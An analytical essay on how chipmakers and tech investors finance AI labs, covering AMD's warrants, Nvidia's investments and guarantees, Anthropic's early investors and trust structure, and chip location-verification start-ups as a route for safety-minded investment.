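At $454 a share, the 160 million shares are worth $72.6 billion, the value given in Scott's *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (2026), published on 24 November. But OpenAI couldn't collect all of them at that price, because the last block requires a share price of $600. At $600, they would be worth $96 billion.

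The warrant is best understood as a discount. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat it as one for tax purposes, and the document calls it an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases". If a chip draws 1.5 kilowatts and costs $50,000 to install, as in the earlier examples, six gigawatts of chips cost $200 billion. At $454 a share, the warrant would be worth more than a third of that price. When the companies signed, AMD's shares cost about $165, so the warrant was worth about $26 billion, or 13% of the price.

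AMD's other shareholders pay for this discount, since they will own a smaller part of the company. But the shares rose by about 24% on the day of the announcement, which added more than $60 billion to AMD's value.

In February 2026 AMD made a similar agreement with Meta, also for up to six gigawatts and 160 million shares, according to Evertiq's *AMD and Meta sign multi-year deal for up to 6GW* (2026). If both customers earn all their shares, each will own 8.2% of AMD.

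The warrant gives OpenAI no votes until it buys the shares. After that, it could be one of AMD's largest shareholders, but it would probably be tempted to sell because it needs cash for data centres. OpenAI has influence sooner as a customer, and a customer that might buy six gigawatts of chips can get product changes that a shareholder with 9% of the votes would struggle to win. OpenAI says the two companies share technical expertise to improve their product plans, and Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom version of AMD's chip.

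### Who gets the chips when there are too few

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 chips a quarter and charges $30,000 each, but customers want 150,000 at that price. At $45,000, demand would fall to 100,000 and everyone willing to pay would get chips. If the chipmaker instead sells to those same buyers at $30,000, each chip is worth at least $15,000 more to them than they pay. The chipmaker is then giving at least $1.5 billion of benefits every quarter to customers it chooses.

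The supplier also decides when each customer gets its chips. A lab that gets its chips six months late may have to train its next model six months late. Customers therefore have reason to keep the supplier happy, for instance by also ordering its networking equipment or by not announcing a switch to a competitor.

NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the period to 26 July, mentions "certain supply constraints" and shows that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. These commitments reserve memory and factory time for years ahead, which may leave less for other chip designers. Jensen Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tries to allocate its chips fairly, but outsiders can't check this because Nvidia doesn't publish who is waiting for chips or for how long.

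Equity makes the relationship between a chip supplier and an AI lab last longer than a single order. A supplier that owns part of a lab shares in what the lab earns using the supplier's chips, and if the lab expects shares in the supplier, it loses money by buying elsewhere.

The terms also reflect which company needs the deal more. AMD was far behind Nvidia in AI chips, so it had to offer OpenAI and Meta its own shares for almost nothing. Nvidia pays for most of its shares in customers, but in the quarter to July 2026 it also received warrants from listed companies, which it valued at $824 million. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that when AMD agreed in July 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of MI450 chips, it promised to invest up to $5 billion in the lab.

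### What Nvidia has promised and what it has paid

Headlines about Nvidia's investments usually give the largest amount it might invest. The table separates these maximums from what is known to have happened since. Most of the figures come from *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies.

| Company | Announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
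| OpenAI | Up to $100 billion (September 2025) | Reportedly reduced to $30 billion in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Upper limit only |
| Intel | $5 billion (September 2025) | Paid in December 2025, for about 4% of the company |
| Synopsys, chip design software | $2 billion (December 2025) | Paid |
| Marvell, networking and custom chips | $2 billion (2026) | Announced amount only |
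| IREN, data centres | Up to $2.1 billion (2026) | Upper limit only |

The OpenAI plan shows that an announced investment can differ greatly from what is actually paid. In November 2025, Nvidia described the plan as a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems, but the two companies had signed only a letter of intent. Nvidia probably took time to pay even the smaller sum of $30 billion. Its net additions to its holdings in all private companies came to $17.9 billion in the three months to 26 April 2026.

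The totals are more reliable. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It had signed commitments for another $25 billion, of which $18 billion was due by January 2027. The holdings on its balance sheet rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026), to $109.7 billion by 25 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Part of that increase came from rising share prices, so Nvidia paid less for the holdings than their stated value.

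Nvidia's largest promise to OpenAI is a guarantee that involves no shares. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to $105 billion, but only if OpenAI defaults. The leases cover 4.25 gigawatts and last 20 years, and the first buildings should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

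### Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips through their cloud businesses, so investing in a lab can also bring them a large customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in exchange for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, it will receive at least four dollars of sales for every dollar of the new investment.

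Google made a similar offer the same month, with $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. It had already agreed in October 2025 to give Anthropic access to up to one million of its chips. Court documents from 2025 show that Google then owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat, so any influence it had over the lab came from providing money and chips.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic followed the same pattern. Nvidia announced it together with Anthropic's plan to run its AI model Claude on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also offered to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

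### What the deals changed

The clearest effect is that OpenAI can't fill the Ohio campus with AMD chips, however good they become, unless the exceptions allow it. A rule that covers 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years gives Nvidia real influence over OpenAI. But Nvidia got that rule in exchange for a guarantee, and it could have made the same deal without owning any OpenAI shares.

The evidence is weaker for the share deals. OpenAI was already working with AMD on two earlier generations of chips, so the warrant did not introduce it to a new supplier. The warrant probably made OpenAI buy more from AMD, and sooner, but a lab that was short of chips might have done that anyway. Amazon's investment probably helped it become Anthropic's primary training partner in 2024. But Anthropic has since also taken investment from Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it uses or plans to use chips from all four companies,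 so no single investor has been able to keep it away from the others.

These deals are likely to help labs grow faster. Nvidia says labs and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand but can't borrow as cheaply as large, established companies, and that this could delay data centres. Its guarantee lets OpenAI sign leases that a landlord might otherwise refuse. Nvidia has an interest in describing its help as necessary, but the claim is plausible for a lab that loses money and wants to rent several gigawatts of data centre capacity.

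The AMD warrant also gives OpenAI a financial reason not to slow down, though it might still do so. The warrant offers an average of about 27 million shares per gigawatt, worth $12 billion at $454 a share. If OpenAI paused its expansion for a year to deal with a safety problem and its last gigawatt arrived after October 2030, it would lose the shares tied to that gigawatt.

None of the published terms requires a lab to test its models, protect them from theft or limit what customers do with them. AMD's unpublished conditions could include such a requirement, though AMD describes them as technical and commercial. There is no public evidence that any of these investments changed a lab's safety practice.

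### Circular financing

Critics say these deals inflate demand. A chipmaker invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports higher sales, and its share price rises. SOMO quotes an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush as saying that Nvidia's investments fit "squarely into the circular investment theme".

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia chips. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares bought for $10 billion. In cash terms, those shares cost it the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips. If the lab fails and the shares end up worth $1 billion, Nvidia has lost $1.5 billion overall, although it initially reported a large profit.

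This would be an attractive trade for a chipmaker with unsold chips, but it is much less attractive during a shortage, when Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash. Such financing then mainly affects which customers get the chips and has little effect on total sales. The charge will matter more if supply catches up and Nvidia starts funding customers who would otherwise have bought nothing.

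Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of its 2027 financial year, so at most 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue could have come from that money. The true proportion must be lower, since companies such as Intel and Synopsys aren't raising money to buy AI chips. But the limit was just over 1% a year earlier, so critics now have a much stronger case.

Nvidia replies that its customers have real demand and lack only the capital to meet it. Its sales figures partly support this. In the quarter to July 2026, $48.7 billion of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies, most of which can pay from their own profits. But some of these companies rent the chips to labs that Nvidia has funded, so the sales aren't entirely independent of its investments.

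Nvidia's support also goes beyond share purchases. Smaller cloud companies buy its chips, and Nvidia has promised to pay them up to $36 billion, typically over six years, for any computing on those chips that they can't rent to anyone else. This will cost Nvidia little if demand holds up, but if demand collapses, Nvidia will have to pay for unwanted computing just as its own sales fall and its shares in AI companies lose value.

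Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent adds to the same risk. It is capped at $105 billion, nearly half of Nvidia's shareholders' equity of $229 billion in July, although Nvidia's obligations start only as the buildings open and shrink as OpenAI pays. Someone who buys Nvidia shares for exposure to chips is therefore also betting that labs can pay their bills.

SOMO has another objection, which applies even if the demand is real. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run directly on other companies' chips, which ties developers to Nvidia. Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds between 2021 and 2025, and start-ups it funds early are likely to build on its systems. SOMO argues this steers AI towards methods that need many chips. That would worry a safety-minded investor who thinks more compute makes AI more dangerous. But labs also use so much compute because larger models have worked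 better, and SOMO doesn't show what labs would have built without Nvidia's money.

### Adding safety conditions

The AMD warrant could easily have included a safety condition. For example, one block of shares could have vested only if an independent audit showed that OpenAI's data centres could keep thieves from copying its models. A block containing a tenth of the shares would now be worth $7.3 billion, far more than an audit costs, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to pass.

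AMD had little reason to ask for this, because if OpenAI failed the audit, AMD would have to either withhold shares from a customer it badly wanted or ignore the failure. The warrant lets the two companies change or waive any term by written agreement, so they could drop a safety condition whenever it became inconvenient. To prevent that, a safety-minded investor would need to sign the contract too and have the right to block such a change.

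To obtain that right, the investor has to offer something the other parties want. The smallest investments in the table are about $2 billion. A $10 billion safety fund, the largest in the earlier examples, could make five investments of that size. If it put no more than a tenth of its money into one company, it could invest $1 billion, which would be enough to get a meeting with any lab. A $1 billion investment would be half the size of Nvidia's in Marvell and a fifth of what AMD may invest in Anthropic.

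The fund would have no chips to offer. AMD's deal with Anthropic is for two gigawatts, which would cost about $67 billion to install on the same assumptions as before. The $5 billion investment is less than a tenth of that. A lab that can get chips and money from AMD, Nvidia, Amazon or Google has little reason to accept less money, no chips and an extra condition from the fund.

A fund could do better by backing companies that the big suppliers have turned down, or by joining a larger group of lenders. Suppose a data-centre company needs $3 billion and has found only $2.5 billion. An investor who supplies the last $500 million can ask for much more than one who supplies the first $500 million, because the project may not go ahead without it. The investor could ask for secure facilities or the right to inspect how tenants use the chips. But the investment might also create a data centre that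 would not otherwise exist, so the conditions have to do enough good to justify the extra compute.

Persuading a supplier may be more promising than outbidding it. Nvidia insisted on exclusive use of the Ohio campus because that served its business. It might also insist on strong security, since a serious accident or theft could lead to laws that reduce chip sales. Hiring a few specialists who could draft a workable security clause and convince Nvidia's lawyers would cost far less than buying a stake in the company.

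### Compute for safety research

Safety-minded donors can also pay for compute directly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips and gives researchers free use of it. Its users are mainly university groups that study how to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse, and that couldn't otherwise afford to experiment on large models. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, renting that many A100s all year would cost

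256 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $3.4 million

The cluster, including its servers and cooling, probably draws about a quarter of a megawatt. OpenAI reported having about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025, more than 7,000 times as much, and much of that was newer hardware that does more computation per kilowatt.

A donor with $100 million could provide far more. At $3 per chip-hour, the money would rent about 3,800 newer chips for a year. Buying would make sense for a longer programme. At an installed price of $50,000 each, the same money would buy 2,000 chips, which might stay useful for about five years. Their electricity would cost about $2 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the owner would also pay for staff and repairs. Owning the chips protects researchers from a shortage, because no cloud company can raise the rent or give their chips to a larger customer.

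Compute can't replace everything researchers need. Some of the most important experiments require access to a frontier lab's own models, which the lab may refuse no matter how many chips a donor offers. Other projects lack skilled people, so extra chips would sit idle. Before signing a lease, a donor should therefore ask researchers what they would run with more compute.

Shares can also pay for compute. If $100 million of shares returns 7% a year, the profits can rent about 270 newer chips all year without reducing the original sum, though this would change with chip prices and the market. That is slightly more chips than the Center for AI Safety has today, and they would be considerably faster.

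## Early stakes in small companies: Anthropic and chip-security start-ups

A $10 billion fund could buy less than 1% of Anthropic today. In May 2021, the company's entire first funding round raised $124 million. Investors who can't afford a meaningful part of Nvidia could buy into other companies much earlier, when a small sum still buys a large share. Anthropic is a good test of this idea because people who worried about AI supplied most of its early money.

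### Who bought in, and what they got

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, led Anthropic's first funding round. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) dates it to 28 May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit.

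NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives the company's value in that round as about $461 million, while CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million. Investors in the round therefore bought between a fifth and just over a quarter of Anthropic. Nvidia was worth about $405 billion that day, so the same money would have bought 0.03% of that company.

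| Investor | Payment | Votes or board role | What happened to the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | About $60 million, in 2021 and 2022 | At most about 1% of the general shareholder vote today | Worth $15.6 billion at the 2026 offer price |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Part of the $124 million round | Moskovitz was a board observer without a vote | Moved to a non-profit in early 2025 |
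| FTX | $500 million, in 2022 | Non-voting shares | Sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Tallinn's stake was then worth about 260 times what he had paid, according to CzechCrunch, which cites a *Forbes* estimate that he owns 1.15% of the company. If he had put $60 million into Nvidia on the day of the first round, it would have grown to about $500 million by early December 2026.

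Few start-ups do this well, and Tallinn has backed more than a hundred. If an investor puts equal sums into 100 start-ups, and one returns 260 times the money put into it while the others return nothing, the investor ends up with 2.6 times the total invested.

Tallinn can't spend most of the gain yet. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that some holders of more than 0.5% must wait up to a year to sell, and that the shares traded below $83 on 24 November. Tallinn has acknowledged that this limits his giving, and that his policy of investing in start-ups and donating the proceeds works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

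FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had to sell much earlier. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran it, said he was making money to give it away. FTX supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in its second round. It then went bankrupt, and in November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX still held about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

FTX's administrators sold two thirds of the stake in March 2024 for about $880 million. Data Center Dynamics reports that the largest buyer, a fund owned by Abu Dhabi's government, paid $500 million. The administrators sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, or $30 each, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. FTX's creditors got back about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. If the administrators had kept the shares and later funding rounds had cut the stake to a quarter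 of its size, it would still have been worth about $21 billion at the 2026 offer price.

The sale also shows that an early stake may not stay with an owner who cares about safety. If FTX's shares had carried votes, many of those votes could have ended up with a foreign government.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up a structure that separates control from ownership, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but the ordinary shares together have only 49.9% of the general shareholder vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with the other 50.1%. The general vote elects three of the seven directors.

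The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. It holds one special share, which gives it no claim on Anthropic's profits. The Trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

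So even an investor who bought every ordinary share could not elect a director without the founders' support. To influence the board majority, a safety-minded person would have to persuade the trustees or become a trustee, and neither requires owning shares.

The Trust doesn't run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and management on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

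Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated mission and the interests of people its work affects. Directors who gave up revenue for safety would therefore be on firmer legal ground than directors of an ordinary company. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

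But the Trust has had the right to elect a majority only since February 2026, so it has had little chance to show what it would do in a serious dispute. In 2024 it left some of its own trustee seats vacant for months. Because trustees choose their successors, outsiders have no easy way to replace them if they become too close to management.

### Did the early investors change Anthropic?

Moskovitz attended Anthropic's board meetings and owned a stake that would be worth billions. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, was a voting director of Anthropic until 2024. Few shareholders get this close to a company's decisions. Yet on the day of the listing, Moskovitz was publicly asking Anthropic to slow down.

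*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes Dustin Moskovitz's statement to the *New York Times* that he and Cari Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". He added that Anthropic and the other leading labs should stop racing. A spokesman said the couple had moved their shares to a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling them. This reduces their conflict of interest but doesn't give them more influence over Anthropic.

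Tallinn hoped to influence AI companies by talking to the people who run them. According to CzechCrunch, he told the Estonian newspaper *Äripäev* that he invests in such companies to be there for those conversations. He may have changed some decisions this way, but there is no public example of one.

The early investors may have helped most by not demanding fast profits. Tallinn believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their initial strategy. Investors who shared the founders' concerns probably made it easier to spend the first years on research. But the founders might have kept control without them. Conventional investors later accepted the Trust, though Anthropic says a partner at one of them, the venture capital firm Spark Capital, became a director in connection with the company's third funding round in 2023.

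### Did their money speed up the race?

Anthropic started as a small research company and now competes to build the most capable models. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Critics say the early investors helped create another competitor in a race those investors feared. Tallinn partly conceded this when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that a safety-focused company was great to have but also "proliferation".

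His main defence is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. Ámbito reports that before he invested, he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds, so that his money would replace someone else's instead of adding to the total. His other argument amounts to mission hedging, since the investment gives him more to donate if AI advances quickly.

The defence is plausible for the first round, since the founders had already led important work at OpenAI. But a venture fund that loses a deal to Tallinn still has its money and might put it into another AI company. And if Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, Tallinn's investment did little for its safety research either. He could still add his influence on the founders and the donations he makes from the profit.

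FTX's money would probably have been harder to replace. The $500 million was four times the whole first round, and it came before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund language models. Anthropic might have raised as much from others, but probably later or on worse terms. A new lab with no product is one of the clearest cases for staying out under the rule against funding AI companies that may be short of money.

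Investors also lend a company their reputation. Tallinn accepts that his backing may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. His refusal probably didn't slow the company, but he can criticise it without risking his own money.

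### How a chip can prove where it is

A start-up that makes chips easier to monitor is less likely to speed up AI than a new lab. It would sell hardware-enabled mechanisms, one of the simplest of which checks that an exported chip is still in the country its buyer named.

The check relies on two things: a secret number inside the chip and the speed of light. The manufacturer puts a different secret number, called a private key, into each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip can use its private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm which chip signed it. The check then has four steps:

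1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could have been.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

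d = 300 × t/2

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Johor in Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore. A server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from the chip after 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in China, because a reply from even Hainan, China's southernmost large island, would have to travel almost 2,000 kilometres and take at least 13 milliseconds.

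A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. The server therefore repeats the test and uses the fastest reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but can't make a distant chip seem closer by relaying its messages through a computer in Johor, because they still have to travel the whole distance.

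However, someone who extracts the private key can put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which will then reply in place of a chip in China. The check also shows where the chip is only at the moment it replies, so an owner could move the chip between checks. More frequent checks make this harder.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip or what they are doing with it. A company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Johor over the internet, and the check will still correctly place the chip in Malaysia. To detect a dangerous training run, inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed, which are much harder to get without exposing the owner's secrets.

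### Who would make chipmakers use it?

Lucid Computing, a start-up founded by the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, develops software to verify where AI chips are. In 2025 it joined the first group of companies at Seldon, an accelerator for start-ups working on AI safety and security.

The same money buys a much larger share of a start-up this size. If a safety-minded fund pays $2 million for new shares in a chip-security company that is worth $20 million after the investment, the fund owns 10% and can probably negotiate for a board seat. At Nvidia's value in early December 2026, $2 million buys 0.00006% of the company. The start-up also receives the money and can use it to hire engineers.

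But a 10% stake in a company that checks chips gives an investor no control over the companies that make or use them. Smugglers won't volunteer for location checks, so the first customers will be honest data-centre owners, whose chips least need checking but who want to show that they follow the rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exporters sell a million chips and smugglers divert 50,000 of them. If the owners of 600,000 legitimately held chips voluntarily install the software, it finds no smuggled chips. Of the 400,000 chips without the software, 350,000 are also legitimately held.

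Now suppose every chip has to pass a check each month. All 50,000 smuggled chips fail or don't respond, as do 1% of the 950,000 legitimate ones because of breakdowns and network faults. Officials then have 59,500 chips to investigate, 84% of them smuggled. They can refuse to let a buyer import more chips until it accounts for the missing ones. The rule makes the difference, since the software is the same in both cases.

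A government could make location checks a condition of an export licence, as the Chip Security Act proposes. Cloud companies could also require them of the smaller companies whose data centres they rent. Nvidia could do the most without waiting for a law, since it designs the chips and controls much of the software that runs on them.

Nvidia has opposed features that would let outsiders disable its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned the company about alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit such features. His objection to kill switches is reasonable, since they would be very valuable to an attacker. It is weaker against a timing check, which only measures how quickly a chip replies and can't turn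 it off.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software to help data-centre owners monitor their chips. The software can estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, so Nvidia seems to accept that the method is technically feasible. But smugglers could choose not to install the software.

This is awkward for a start-up that sells the same service, because Nvidia already has the keys and the customers and can give the software away. But an independent company doesn't lose sales when it finds smuggled chips, so a government might prefer its reports to Nvidia's. The start-up would still need Nvidia's cooperation to check the signatures.

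### Equity or a grant

A donor can pay for the same engineering with a grant. The main advantage of buying shares is that the investor may get some money back and can spend it again. Suppose the fund's 10% stake shrinks to 7% as the start-up sells shares to others, and there is a 10% chance that a larger company buys the start-up for $100 million. Otherwise the shares become worthless. The expected return is

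0.10 × 0.07 × $100 million = $0.7 million

The fund's $2 million investment therefore has an expected net cost of $1.3 million. If all the work it funds is as useful as the work a grant would fund, the fund can expect to pay 35% less than it would by making a $2 million grant.

But a start-up has to find customers, and they may not want what governments need. If only half of its work helps with enforcement, the fund gets $1 million of useful work for $1.3 million, or 77 cents' worth for each dollar. A grant spent entirely on useful work gets a full dollar's worth. In this example, shares are better only if more than 65% of the start-up's work is useful for safety.

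Shares also give the owner a reason to oppose some of the best outcomes. Governments might adopt a location check sooner if its design were public and any chipmaker could use it for free. Nvidia might copy the idea and build it into every chip. A donor would count either as a success, but either could leave the start-up with nothing to sell. Its shareholders would do better if a law required the start-up's patented product, even if that made the law harder to pass.

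A grantmaker can require the recipient to publish the design and let independent experts attack it. Tallinn has funded this kind of work through grants. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps him and other donors choose projects, ran a grant round for secure hardware that could enforce new rules as governments agree on them.

Buying shares makes more sense for some products. A server that detects tampering can help inspectors and also protect a lab's models from theft, so customers have their own reasons to pay for it. The start-up may then attract ordinary investors and grow beyond what donors could fund. A company with paying customers also learns whether its equipment works in a real data centre, which a research project might never show.

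An investor who chooses shares should try to obtain rights that don't depend on the size of the stake. If a start-up sells a fifth of itself in each of four later rounds, a 10% stake falls to 4.1%. Anthropic's Trust keeps its four directors no matter how many shares the company issues. An early investor in a chip-security company could similarly ask for a special share that lets it block one decision, such as selling the company to a chipmaker that intends to shelve its product. Later investors would pay less for a company with this restriction, so its founders might refuse.
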